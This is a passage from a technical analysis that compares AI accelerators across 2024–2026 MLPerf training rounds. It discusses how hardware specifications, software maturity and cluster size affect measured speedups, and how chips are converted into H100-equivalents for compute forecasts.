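The hardware's contribution is hard to isolate when the number format changes too. Eight H100s fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in just over 28 minutes in June 2024, and eight B200s took 7.9 minutes in June 2026. The 2026 time comes from Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight*, which labels the entry "GB200". However, the entry was faster than AMD's MI355X, and What The Chip Happened's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, an investor page computed from the published results, ranks the B200 ahead of the MI355X at this size and the GB200 behind it.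 The entry is therefore treated here as a B200 result. The 3.6-fold speedup exceeds the FP8 compute ratio of 2.3, so the chip alone can't explain it. FP4 and two years of software work must account for a good part of the gain.

Some published speedups also depend on a slow baseline. What The Chip Happened reports that eight GB300s were 5.4 times as fast as eight H200s on the same fine-tuning test and 4.05 times as fast at pretraining Llama 3.1 8B. The GB300s fine-tuned Llama 2 in 5.6 minutes, which implies about 30 minutes for the H200s. But eight H200s had finished the test in 24.7 minutes in 2024, and the GB300s were 4.4 times as fast as that. Few companies spend time tuning an old chip for a new round, so comparing a new chip with an old chip's latest entry can exaggerate the gain.

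### Vera Rubin in the November 2026 round

NVIDIA (2026) compares Vera Rubin with the GB300 on all seven tests of the round, using equal numbers of the two chips in each comparison. On DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 Vera Rubin chips took 4.14 minutes and 1,024 GB300s took 8.03, so Vera Rubin was 1.94 times as fast, which Nvidia rounds to 2.

| Test | Type of job | Chips | Vera Rubin speed ÷ GB300 speed |
|---|---|---|---|
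| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | Pretraining, mixture of experts | 1,024 | 1.94 |
| gpt-oss 20B | Pretraining, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pretraining, dense | 72 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Fine-tuning, dense | 72 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Reinforcement learning, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.4 |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5 |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation | 128 | 1.4 |

A forecaster who had seen only the DeepSeek-V3 result would have overestimated the gain on the other tests by 21–39%, and one who had seen only the reinforcement-learning result would have underestimated the DeepSeek-V3 gain by 28%. Picking a benchmark with the same kind of model doesn't remove the problem, since DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss 20B are both mixtures of experts, but gpt-oss 20B gained no more than a dense model did. The November round also dropped the Llama 3.1 405B test, so its largest dense pretraining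 model has only 8 billion parameters. Any estimate of Vera Rubin's speed on a dense model with several hundred billion parameters still has to come from other kinds of model.

All seven gains are well below Vera Rubin's 3.5-fold lead in FP8 compute. The constant-MFU estimate in FP8 would have been 80% too high for DeepSeek-V3. With the worked example's B200 shares (41% compute, 25% memory and 34% network), the additive rule predicts a gain over the GB300 of 2.4 in FP8, 2.1 in FP4 and 1.8 in BF16. Its FP8 prediction is only about 20% above the measured DeepSeek-V3 gain. The ratio of BF16 peaks, 1.6, is closer to most of the results than any of these predictions, though this may be luck, since recent Nvidia entries do much of their arithmetic in smaller formats.

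Several gains are lower than all of Vera Rubin's specification ratios, which is a bigger problem for the additive rule. The smallest ratio is 1.6, for BF16 compute, and the smallest bandwidth ratio is 1.7, for NVLink. (An automatic summary on Nvidia's page gives NVLink as 3.6 TB/s, but Nvidia had cut that figure to 3 TB/s in October. With 3.6, the ratio would be 2.0 and the shortfall larger.) No mixture of these ratios can give a gain of 1.4 or 1.5. Either the new chips reached a smaller share of their specifications than the GB300s did, or part of each training step didn't get faster.

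The unchanged part would have to be large. If everything else in the step ran twice as fast on Vera Rubin, a gain of 1.6 would mean that 25% of the GB300's step time stayed the same. The unchanged share would be 33% for a gain of 1.5 and 43% for a gain of 1.4, but only 3% for the DeepSeek-V3 gain of 1.94.

Some evidence suggests that small models do spend this much time on fixed delays. According to NVIDIA's account of the June round, engineers recorded the whole training step in advance so that the GPU no longer had to wait for instructions from the CPU, and fused small operations with neighbouring matrix multiplications. These changes sped up DeepSeek-V3 by a little more than 8% and gpt-oss 20B by 93%, so the small model had been spending nearly half its time on work that software could remove. Some of its remaining time probably doesn't depend on any of the three specifications.

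The reinforcement-learning result is the most surprising. Reinforcement learning depends more on memory bandwidth than pretraining does, and Vera Rubin has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300, yet it was only 1.4 times as fast. The cause could be memory latency, switching between generating text and updating the model, or immature software. This was a new kind of test and used just 64 chips, so we can't tell from the result which it was.

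#### The baseline for DeepSeek-V3

The factor of 1.94 may also overstate the gain from the chip itself. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that 256 Vera Rubin chips took 16 minutes on DeepSeek-V3. In June, 256 GB300s took 27.6 minutes, so the gain at this size is only a factor of about 1.7, even though the GB300s used software five months older. The November GB300 entry with 1,024 chips was relatively slow, using 16% more chip time (minutes × chips) than the June entry with 256.

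In the same round, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Vera Rubin chips in 17.65 minutes. A run on 256 GB200s took 48.40 minutes, which makes Vera Rubin 2.7 times as fast. However, an earlier run on 256 GB200s, in June, took 33.4 minutes. CoreWeave's run was 1.9 times as fast as that, and Nvidia's own 16-minute run was 2.1 times as fast. The two Vera Rubin times differ by only 10%, while the two GB200 times differ by 45%, so the estimate of Vera Rubin's speedup depends mostly on which GB200 time is used.

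A factor of about 2 over the GB200 is also well short of the factor of 4 that Nvidia projects for a 10-trillion-parameter model. The projection could still hold if it includes a switch to FP4, or if a model that large gains much more from the new network. The November round included no model of that size.

### Why the GB300 is faster than the GB200

The GB300 has the same BF16 and FP8 peaks, memory bandwidth and NVLink bandwidth as the GB200, so it would be hard to predict any gain from these figures. But NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that the GB300 is up to 1.6 times as fast with the same number of chips. The GB300 does have 1.5 times the FP4 peak, about 1.5 times the memory capacity, a higher power limit and twice the bandwidth to other racks.

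In its technical account of the June 2026 round, Nvidia attributes the gain to memory capacity and power. Its announcement of the same results, *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, also cites the higher FP4 compute. Neither mentions the faster links between racks. The technical account compares entries from the June round with some from November 2025, so part of the lead in its chart may come from newer software.

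The DeepSeek-V3 times in Mujtaba's list allow a comparison within one round.

| Chips | GB200, minutes | GB300, minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 1.21 |
| 2,048 | 7.84 | 5.54 | 1.42 |
| 4,096 | 4.38 | 3.09 | 1.42 |
| 8,192 | 3.34 | 2.02 | 1.65 |

FP4 is unlikely to explain these gains, because the DeepSeek-V3 recipe that Nvidia describes uses 8-bit numbers. It may contribute on other tests, since 64 of the 227 results in the June round used 4-bit formats, 39 of them Nvidia's NVFP4, according to What The Chip Happened. Even there, if matrix multiplication takes 50–70% of a step and FP4 makes it 1.5 times as fast, the whole step becomes only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

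Memory capacity more likely explains the 1.21-fold gain at 256 chips. Recording the whole step in advance needs extra memory. According to Nvidia, the GB300 has room for this without recomputing layers or using a less efficient layout, and it can split the model over smaller groups of chips, which reduces communication. Full recomputation would make a step up to a third longer, so avoiding even part of it could produce most of the gain. In the Megatron Core tests, the GB300 had nearly the same lead on this model, 18%.

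Higher power probably contributes too, as KRAI concluded for the H200's lead over the GH200. No one has published results for the GB300 at the GB200's power limit, so the effects of power and memory capacity have not been separated.

Neither memory nor power explains why the lead grows with the size of the cluster. If they make a chip 1.21 times as fast, its lead should be roughly the same on 8,192 chips. Faster links between racks would help more in larger clusters, where each chip has less arithmetic to overlap with the exchange of data. If the 1.21 applies at every size and the rest of the lead comes from links that are twice as fast, the GB200s must have spent about 29% of each step waiting for their links between racks on 2,048 and 4,096 chips, and 53% on 8,192.

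A share of 29% is plausible, but 53% seems high. Different companies also submitted the two largest runs, CoreWeave the one on GB300 and Nvidia the one on GB200. CoreWeave may have tuned its cluster better, so some of the gain of 1.65 may not come from the chip.

The smaller tests show how large such differences can be. By Mujtaba's training times for Llama 3.1 8B, the GB300 was 1.3 times as fast as the baseline on 8 chips, 1.5 times on 16, 1.9 times on 32 and 1.3 times on 64. At least the 8-chip and 64-chip baselines are B200s in ordinary servers. The 32-chip ratio is high because the baseline entry was slow, taking 39 minutes, only 20% less than a similar entry on 16 chips.

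Results for Llama 3.1 405B also suggest a moderate gain. NVIDIA lists 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell chips in the 2025 rounds. In June 2026, CoreWeave took 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GB300s, which it advertised as near-parity with 20% fewer GPUs. The earlier run used 1.28 times as many chip-minutes. Some of that gain comes from newer software and the smaller cluster, so the gain from hardware alone is probably below 1.28.

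A gain of about 1.2 is therefore better supported than 1.6 for comparing the chips themselves. Someone planning a cluster of many thousands of chips could reasonably expect a larger gain, because the faster links would matter at that scale.

### How results change with cluster size

Scaling efficiency is the speed-up from adding chips, divided by the ratio of the new chip count to the old. Vera Rubin's time on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 16 minutes to 4.14 when Nvidia went from 256 to 1,024 chips, an efficiency of 97%. The test took 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s and 1.38 minutes on 10,240, the largest scale in the November round. Ten times as many chips made training only 5.8 times as fast, an efficiency of 58%.

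These two percentages are for very different increases in size, so the last column of the table shows each result as an average efficiency per doubling.

| Chip and round | Number of chips | Minutes | Efficiency | Per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin, November | 256 to 1,024 | 16 to 4.14 | 97% | 98% |
| GB300, November | 1,024 to 10,240 | 8.03 to 1.38 | 58% | 85% |
| GB300, June | 256 to 2,048 | 27.6 to 5.54 | 62% | 85% |
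| GB300, June | 2,048 to 4,096 | 5.54 to 3.09 | 90% | 90% |
| GB300, June | 4,096 to 8,192 | 3.09 to 2.02 | 76% | 76% |
| GB200, June | 256 to 8,192 | 33.4 to 3.34 | 31% | 79% |

Training in CoreWeave's tests was 2.7 times as fast on 8,192 chips as on 2,048, which is 69% efficiency, though CoreWeave calls this scaling "near-linear". Most of the loss came in the last doubling.

In a separate report on DeepSeek-V3 pretraining, NVIDIA found that GB300s kept 98.5% of their throughput per chip between 256 and 1,024 chips. That is slightly more than Vera Rubin's 97%, although the Vera Rubin figure is based on time to a quality target rather than throughput alone. The results therefore don't show that Vera Rubin scales better than the GB300. Both chips scale well in this range, and the steep losses occur on clusters several times larger.

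The minimum batch explains much of the difference between these ranges. A batch of 15,360 texts gives each chip 60 texts on a 256-chip cluster and 15 on a 1,024-chip cluster. The larger cluster needs no extra data with this batch, and both have plenty of arithmetic to overlap with communication. On 10,240 chips, the same batch averages 1.5 texts per chip. The submitter has to accept this or use a larger batch, which usually means training on more tokens to reach the target.

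In the approximation for critical batch size, the total number of tokens needed grows at most in proportion to the batch. For example, raising the batch from 15,360 to 20,480 texts would give each of the 10,240 chips two texts and require at most 33% more tokens. The 10,240-chip run used 1.72 times as much chip time as the 1,024-chip run, so its throughput per chip was 23% lower if it needed 33% more tokens, and 42% lower if it needed no more. With a batch of 20,480 texts, extra data could therefore explain up to about half of the efficiency loss, and slower training per chip must explain the rest.

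Some of that slowdown comes from a larger pipeline bubble rather than from communication, because each pipeline handles fewer texts per step. Suppose the layout has four pipeline stages, processes one text at a time and keeps the minimum batch. Each pipeline then handles 60 texts per step on the 1,024-chip cluster and 6 on the 10,240-chip cluster. By the earlier formula, the idle share rises from 5% to 33%, which alone would cut throughput per chip by 30%.

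The smaller tests lose efficiency much sooner. On Llama 3.1 8B, going from 72 to 512 GB300s cut the training time from 11.6 to 4.6 minutes, an efficiency of 35%. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took 5.6 minutes on 8 chips and 0.4 minutes on 512, an efficiency of 22%. Cisco, which makes network equipment, reports about 76–80% efficiency each time it doubled the number of GPUs for language-model pretraining. These tests have less work to divide among the chips, so they are a poor guide to how a large pretraining run would scale.

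A benchmark's cluster size thus affects both a new chip's absolute speed and its apparent gain over the previous chip. The GB300 is 1.2 or 1.65 times as fast as the GB200, depending on the number of chips. For a pretraining run that gives each chip many texts per step, the 256-chip result is more relevant, even if the planned cluster is far larger, because the work per chip is closer to that of the planned run.

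### Gains from software alone

The same chip trains faster as its software improves. Nvidia's throughput on DeepSeek-V3 with GB300s rose from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per chip in three months, a gain of 27%. Over six months, throughput rose 1.5-fold. The 1,648 figure is 33% of the chip's FP8 peak, compared with 25% in the earlier Megatron Core tests.

The improvements Nvidia lists for the June round account for this gain. Recording the step in advance and fusing operations gave just over 8%. Faster routing of tokens to experts gave 5%, better overlap of the exchange between experts with arithmetic gave 8%, and balancing the pipeline stages gave 4%. Multiplied together, these come to 1.27, the same as the three-month gain. These changes raised the chip's useful speed, mostly by removing waiting time and memory traffic, without changing any figure on its data sheet.

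Gains between MLPerf rounds vary much more by test.

| Job | Chips | Earlier result | Later result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, throughput | GB300 | 1,298 teraFLOP/s | 1,648 teraFLOP/s, three months later | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLPerf | 512 GB300 | 5.2 minutes, November 2025 | 4.64 minutes, June 2026 | 1.12 |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning, MLPerf | 512 GB300 | 0.40 minutes, November 2025 | 0.40 minutes, June 2026 | 1.0 |

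The fine-tuning test already finished in 24 seconds at that size, so it had little room to improve. Lambda, another cloud company, cut its best time for Llama 3.1 8B from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes, a 1.23-fold speedup. But Lambda credits both hardware and software, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

Software that starts out poorly tuned can improve far more. Nvidia reports that DeepSeek-V3 training on GB300s sped up about 6-fold with TorchTitan, the PyTorch project's training software, and nearly 10-fold in six months with JAX, which Google develops. Even then, JAX reached 1,025 teraFLOP/s per chip, 38% below Megatron Core. Two teams with identical chips could therefore differ in training speed by more than the average gain from the GB300 to Vera Rubin because of their training software alone.

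Comparisons between generations often combine software gains with hardware gains. Nvidia compares the GB300's 1,648 teraFLOP/s with 606 from "earlier" GB200 results and describes the 2.7-fold difference as roughly threefold in a single generation. If hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.2, as the 256-chip tests suggest, software accounts for a factor of about 2.3. CoreWeave reports that its time to train Llama 3.1 405B fell 2.8-fold in a year, but this combines the effects of new chips, newer software and a different cluster.

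Using results from the same round reduces this problem, but the new chip's software is still younger. Nvidia describes Vera Rubin's software as already highly mature, but reruns after the November deadline were faster on Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 20B and the recommendation test. MLCommons had not verified those reruns. The GB300 will also keep improving, though probably more slowly. If software made Vera Rubin another 27% faster and the GB300 10% faster, a 1.6x speedup would grow to 1.85x.

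## Comparing chips from different makers

Two Nvidia chips run the same software libraries, and their peaks are calculated in much the same way, so many errors cancel when we divide one chip's figures by the other's. Fewer errors cancel when we compare an Nvidia chip with one from AMD, Google or Huawei.

Chip makers may calculate peak FLOPs at different clock speeds. AMD calculates the MI300X's peak of 1,307 teraFLOP/s from 304 compute units running at 2.1 GHz, the chip's highest clock speed. Nvidia calculates the H100's peak of 989 teraFLOP/s at 1.83 GHz, although the chip can briefly reach 1.98 GHz. At 1.98 GHz, the H100's peak would be about 1,070 teraFLOP/s, and the MI300X's lead would shrink from 32% to 22%.

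Headline figures also use different number formats. According to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025), 9,216 of Google's TPU v7 chips, known as Ironwood, reach 42.5 exaFLOP/s. That is 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip in dense FP8. The GB300's FP4 peak is 3.3 times that figure, while its FP8 peak is 1.1 times that figure.

Google Cloud recommends measuring the performance of each part of a chip and dividing it by the listed figure. In its made-up example, chip A has a listed peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s and chip B 2,000, but both reach 1,800 in tests. Chip A's listed memory and link bandwidths are also higher than chip B's, but its measured bandwidths are lower.

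The comparison also depends on the model's design. Google Cloud warns that a model designed for Nvidia's Hopper chips may not make full use of AMD's GPUs, or even of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. gpt-oss-120B has narrow attention blocks that suit GPUs. On a TPU, custom code can avoid padding these blocks but doesn't bring the model up to GPU performance. Changing the width of the blocks would require retraining the model.

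### SemiAnalysis's test of the MI300X

In December 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published a five-month comparison of AMD's MI300X with the H100 and H200. On paper, the MI300X had 1.32 times the H100's compute, 1.58 times its memory bandwidth and 2.4 times its memory capacity, with almost the same link bandwidth. With the H100 shares from the worked example, the additive rule predicts that the MI300X would train 1.25 times as fast as the H100.

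They timed matrix multiplications in shapes from Meta's Llama 70B training, along with memory copies and data exchanges between chips. They then trained four models on single servers: a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT model, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a four-layer stand-in for Llama 3 70B. They also ran a test on two H100 servers and two MI300X servers. The Nvidia chips ran public software without special tuning. For the MI300X, they tried AMD's public release and several builds that AMD engineers had prepared or were still developing.

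| Test | MI300X ÷ H100, expected | MI300X ÷ H100, measured |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 matrix multiplication | 1.32 | 0.86 |
| FP8 matrix multiplication | 1.32 | 0.77 |
| Training on two servers | 1.25 | 0.80–0.91 |

The matrix-multiplication results already used a software build that an AMD engineer had made by hand. With the public release, the MI300X was slower than both Nvidia chips at training every model on one server. The gap was largest on the small GPT model and on Mistral 7B, which uses sliding-window attention (each token looks only at a limited number of earlier ones). The Nvidia chips were more than 2.5 times as fast on those two models.

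A development build from 21 December put the MI300X ahead of both Nvidia chips in BF16 on the two Llama models, though the MI300X still lost on the GPT model and was slightly slower than the H100 on Mistral. AMD hadn't yet merged this code into its own main version. Patel and colleagues argue that the public release is the right basis for comparison because nearly all users run it. That seems right for a small company, but a large lab with its own kernel engineers might have got close to the development results.

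Software caused most of the shortfall. One bug made two standard ways of calling the same matrix multiplication run at different speeds, because one used an older library. AMD's library also chose the wrong algorithm for most matrix shapes, so users had to run a tuning process that took an hour or more and repeat it after minor changes to their code. Five months before publication, a bug in attention and compilation had kept many models below 150 teraFLOP/s.

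An H100 can send 450 GB/s to any other chip in its server through a switch. The MI300X's 448 GB/s is the sum of seven direct links of 64 GB/s, one to each of the other chips. Tensor parallelism over two MI300Xs can therefore use only 64 GB/s, a seventh of the H100's bandwidth, and over four it can use only 189 GB/s. Between servers, both chips had 400 Gb/s links, but the MI300X's all-reduce ran at half the H100's speed for realistic message sizes.

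The study may even flatter the MI300X a little, because it measured throughput alone and gave the AMD chip larger batches.

### AMD's MLPerf entries in 2025 and 2026

AMD had never submitted an MLPerf training result when that study appeared. In June 2025 it entered the MI325X in the Llama 2 70B fine-tuning test, and Genkina reported that the chip was about as fast as the H200. The MI325X has 1.32 times the H200's compute and 1.25 times its memory bandwidth, so it was still slower than its specifications suggest, but the shortfall was smaller than the MI300X's.

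By June 2026 the gap had narrowed further. *MLPerf Training v6.0* (Digital Applied, 2026), a marketing agency's summary of the round, reports that the MI355X came within 5–6% of the B200 on the main language-model tests. The MI355X has 11% more compute than the B200, the same memory bandwidth and 40% less link bandwidth. We'd expect a result slightly below the B200's if the links matter a little and AMD's software is nearly as good as Nvidia's.

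These tests provide little evidence of how the chips perform in large clusters. According to the headline of Schilling's report on the same round (2026), AMD's largest run used eight chips and Nvidia's used about 8,000. AMD's statement mentions multi-node entries, so some of its runs may have been larger. What The Chip Happened notes that the MI355X had no result on DeepSeek-V3, or on a 405-billion-parameter-class model with 1,000 or more chips. Runs inside one server don't test the network between servers, which was one of the MI300X's weakest points.

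### A torus compared with a switched group

In an NVL72 rack, switches connect all 72 GPUs, so a GB300 can send its full 900 GB/s to any other chip in the rack. Its bandwidth to chips outside the rack is 100 GB/s.

Google arranges Ironwood chips in a three-dimensional torus. Each chip has direct links to its two neighbours along each of three directions, and the last chip in every row connects back to the first. An Ironwood's 600 GB/s is split across these six links, at about 100 GB/s each. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between and takes up bandwidth on every link along the way.

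This hardly affects an all-reduce, because chips can pass partial sums from neighbour to neighbour and use all six links at once. The threshold for hiding the gradient exchange behind computation is about 3,800 tokens per chip in BF16 (2,300 × 10^12 ÷ (600 × 10^9)), and in principle it stays the same for thousands of chips. The GB300's threshold is about 2,800 tokens per chip.

Expert parallelism is different because every chip sends data to every other chip. Consider a cube with k chips along each side and links of bandwidth w. A cut through the middle crosses 2k² links, since each row crosses it once in the middle and once where it wraps around. If each chip sends x bytes per second, spread evenly over all the others, about half of the traffic from the k³ ÷ 2 chips on one side must cross the cut:

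(k³ ÷ 2) × (x ÷ 2) ≤ 2k² × w, and therefore x ≤ 8w ÷ k

Usable bandwidth per chip falls as the cube grows. The GB300 column assumes the network between racks runs at full speed at every size.

| Chips exchanging data | Ironwood, GB/s per chip | GB300, GB/s per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 900 | 0.22 |
| 512 | 100 | c. 116 | 0.86 |
| 4,096 | 50 | c. 102 | 0.49 |

For an all-reduce, the Ironwood's network speed is 0.67 times the GB300's at any of these sizes. The data sheets give only that ratio, so an estimate based on them could overstate the Ironwood's relative network speed by a factor of three for a mixture-of-experts model. In Lockwood's DeepSeek-V3 example, where each chip sends 54 GB in the forward pass, the exchange among 64 chips takes 0.06 seconds on GB300s and 0.27 seconds on Ironwoods. The Ironwood's forward arithmetic takes only about 0.13 seconds at its BF16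 peak, so Google's engineers would have to choose another layout or send less data, as DeepSeek did for the H800.

### Ironwood in the November 2026 round

Google (2026) published ten results from the November 2026 MLPerf round, on Ironwood and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. The new reinforcement-learning test allows a comparison between Ironwood and Vera Rubin. On that test, 640 Ironwood chips reached the target accuracy in 18.02 minutes, according to the Chinese newswire report *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (东方财富网, 2026). Nvidia took 10.44 minutes with 1,024 Vera Rubin chips.

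Multiplying chips by minutes gives 11,533 chip-minutes for Ironwood and 10,691 for Vera Rubin, which makes Vera Rubin 8% faster per chip before correcting for cluster size. The Vera Rubin cluster was 1.6 times as large, and in the tests described earlier, Nvidia's chips lost between 2% and 31% of their efficiency each time the number of chips doubled. Correcting for this loss makes a Vera Rubin chip 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood chip.

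Vera Rubin's lead over Ironwood should be far larger based on the specifications, since it has 3.8 times the FP8 peak and 2.6 times the memory bandwidth. Most of the shortfall probably comes from Vera Rubin, which was only 1.4 times as fast as the GB300 on this test with 64 chips. If that lead also holds on 1,024 chips, an Ironwood is 1.0 to 1.3 times as fast as a GB300, even though its compute and memory bandwidth are about 8% lower. This estimate relies on a long chain of assumptions and a single test, and it also depends on how the chips were divided between generating code and learning. Google's training chips spent less than 3% of their time waiting, but that figure doesn't cover the chips that generated the code.

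Tests of text generation gave similar results. SemiAnalysis compared Ironwood with the B200 and B300 in September 2026. On Qwen3.5 397B in FP8, with each user receiving 20 tokens per second, an Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second, a B200 8,903 and a B300 8,925, according to a Chinese report on the tests (卜, *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地，Ironwood每美元性能最高领先B200 50%*). Ironwood was 5% faster than the B200, although it has slightly less memory bandwidth. The Nvidia chips kept an advantage in FP4, which Ironwood has no hardware for.

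Pretraining time for DeepSeek-V3 is harder to predict on Ironwood because of its torus network. The run took 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s. For the same number of Ironwoods, the ratio of FP8 peaks implies 8.7 minutes, and the additive rule, with the B200 shares used for Vera Rubin, implies 9.8 minutes. The additive estimate would rise to 18 minutes if all the network time went into exchanges among 64 chips. Google's results include pretraining, and MLCommons publishes the chip count and time for every entry, so anyone can check a result against this range.

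Google's own engineers also know the chip and its software better than most customers do. Until recently, outside developers who worked in PyTorch had to translate their models into JAX, Google's framework, through a tool with several known problems. Google has been building a version of PyTorch that treats the TPU as a native device, and *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports progress with the PyTorch team and other software projects. The gap matters less for a company already committed to TPUs. Anthropic has committed to more than a million of them, mainly for training, according to SemiAnalysis. Ironwood is also no longer Google's newest chip, since *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two additions to the eighth generation.

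### Huawei's Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C has about 0.76 times the H100's BF16 compute, 0.96 times its memory bandwidth and 0.87 times its scale-up bandwidth. With the H100's shares from the worked example, the additive rule estimates the 910C's BF16 training speed at 0.84 times the H100's. The 910C has no FP8 hardware, so it falls further behind if the H100 uses FP8.

Huawei makes up for slower chips with larger groups. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips through optical links and switches. The chips have a combined BF16 peak of about 290 petaFLOP/s, 1.6 times that of a GB200 NVL72, but there are 5.3 times as many of them. Because the links are switched, each chip can use its 390 GB/s of bandwidth to communicate with any other chip in the group. The 54 GB exchange in the DeepSeek-V3 example would take 0.14 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the 910C's forward arithmetic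 at peak. On paper, a 910C in this group could therefore match or beat an H100 in an eight-chip server on such a model.

The best-documented Ascend training runs used the previous chip, the 910B. In 2025 Huawei reported an MFU above 50% for Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 chips. For Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters, it reported 30% on about 6,000 chips. Both are close to good results on H100s. If the 910C also reached 30%, it would do about 225 useful teraFLOP/s, or 0.71 times the H100's rate in Nvidia's test of Qwen3-235B. But Huawei is the only source for these MFU values, which depend on the peak FLOP/s it used to calculate them.

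Other companies have had more trouble with Ascend chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run for its next model on them, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to training on Nvidia chips. The MFU a chip maker's own team achieves is therefore a poor predictor of the MFU its customers will achieve.

### How large a correction to apply

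The table divides each measured speed ratio by the ratio of peak FLOPs. The matrix-multiplication column uses the rates that Patel and colleagues measured for the MI300X and H100, and the best measured rates given earlier for the MI355X and B200.

| Chips and job | Ratio of peaks | Ratio of measured matrix-multiplication rates | Measured speed ratio | Measured ÷ peak ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
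| MI300X ÷ H100, two servers, 2024 | 1.32 | 0.86 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.61–0.69 |
| MI325X ÷ H200, fine-tuning, 2025 | 1.32 | – | c. 1.0 | c. 0.76 |
| MI355X ÷ B200, main language-model tests, 2026 | 1.11 | 0.90 | c. 0.95 | c. 0.85 |
| Ironwood ÷ GB300, reinforcement learning, 2026 | 0.92 | – | 1.0–1.3 | 1.1–1.4 |

Measured matrix-multiplication rates are the best replacement for peak FLOPs. In the two AMD comparisons that include measured rates, the ratio of those rates is within about 8% of the measured speed ratio, while the ratio of peak FLOPs is 17–65% too high. Both chips' rates should come from the same test. Patel and colleagues criticize a popular benchmark that showed the MI300X nearly level with the H100, because it didn't clear the chip's cache between runs and reported the fastest run instead of a typical one.

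If only data sheets are available, a reasonable estimate of a current AMD chip's training speed relative to an Nvidia chip's is the ratio of their peak FLOPs multiplied by 0.85, with a range of perhaps 0.7 to 1 for that factor. The factor of 0.65 from 2024 is out of date. For Google's TPUs, the evidence doesn't support any reduction, but that evidence comes from one reinforcement-learning test and from text generation. For Huawei's 910C, the company's own results would justify a factor of about 0.9, while DeepSeek's experience would justify a much lower one.

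These factors assume well-tuned software. A team that runs a new chip's public software release on an unusual model could do far worse. For the MI300X on Mistral 7B, for example, the measured ratio was less than a third of the ratio of peaks. For mixture-of-experts models on a torus, the network term must also use the bandwidth for the actual exchange, because no single factor can correct a ratio that ranges from 0.22 to 0.86.

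## What the estimates do in forecasts and export-control analysis

Forecasters who add up the world's AI chips convert each one into H100-equivalents (H100e), because chips such as the H100 and the Vera Rubin differ in computing power. A chip with twice an H100's computing power counts as two. The conversion normally uses only peak FLOPs, not memory or interconnect bandwidth.

### How forecasters calculate H100-equivalents

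*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, converts between chips using total processing performance (TPP), which US export officials also use to decide which chips to control. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits per number, for whichever number format gives the highest result. For the H100 it is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

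Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), used 16-bit peaks.

The table shows how many H100s each chip is worth under four conversions, calculated from the data-sheet figures given earlier. The 8-bit figures for the A100 and the 910C are for integer operations because neither chip has FP8 hardware.

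| Chip | TPP | H100e by TPP | H100e by 8-bit peak | H100e by BF16 peak | H100e by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,800 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
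| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 140,000 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

The three compute columns agree for most chips because halving the bits per number usually doubles peak FLOPs. The exceptions are the GB300, whose FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak, and Vera Rubin, whose FP8 peak is more than four times its BF16 peak.

This matters when a forecaster converts H100-equivalents back into operations. Dean gives training budgets in 16-bit FLOP. If a company owns GB300s and trains in BF16, as Reflection AI mostly did for Beam, converting its chips to H100-equivalents by TPP and then multiplying by the H100's BF16 peak overestimates its compute by 50%. For Vera Rubin, the overestimate is about 120%.

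New chips can also depart from the usual ratio of FP8 to 16-bit speed. In April 2025 Dean projected that Rubin would reach 6 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which would normally mean 12 in FP8. The chip Nvidia released reaches 4 in BF16 and 17.5 in FP8, so the projection was 50% too high and the implied FP8 figure was about 30% too low.

### The case for and against counting only compute

A unit based on compute alone is practical because every maker publishes peak FLOPs and the figures are easy to add across a mixed fleet, whereas the effect of bandwidth depends on the model and how engineers split it across chips. H100-equivalents also convert directly into operations, the unit forecasters use to measure training runs. For example, Dean expects the leading AI company to use an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is about 4 × 10^28 operations over the year at 30% utilization.

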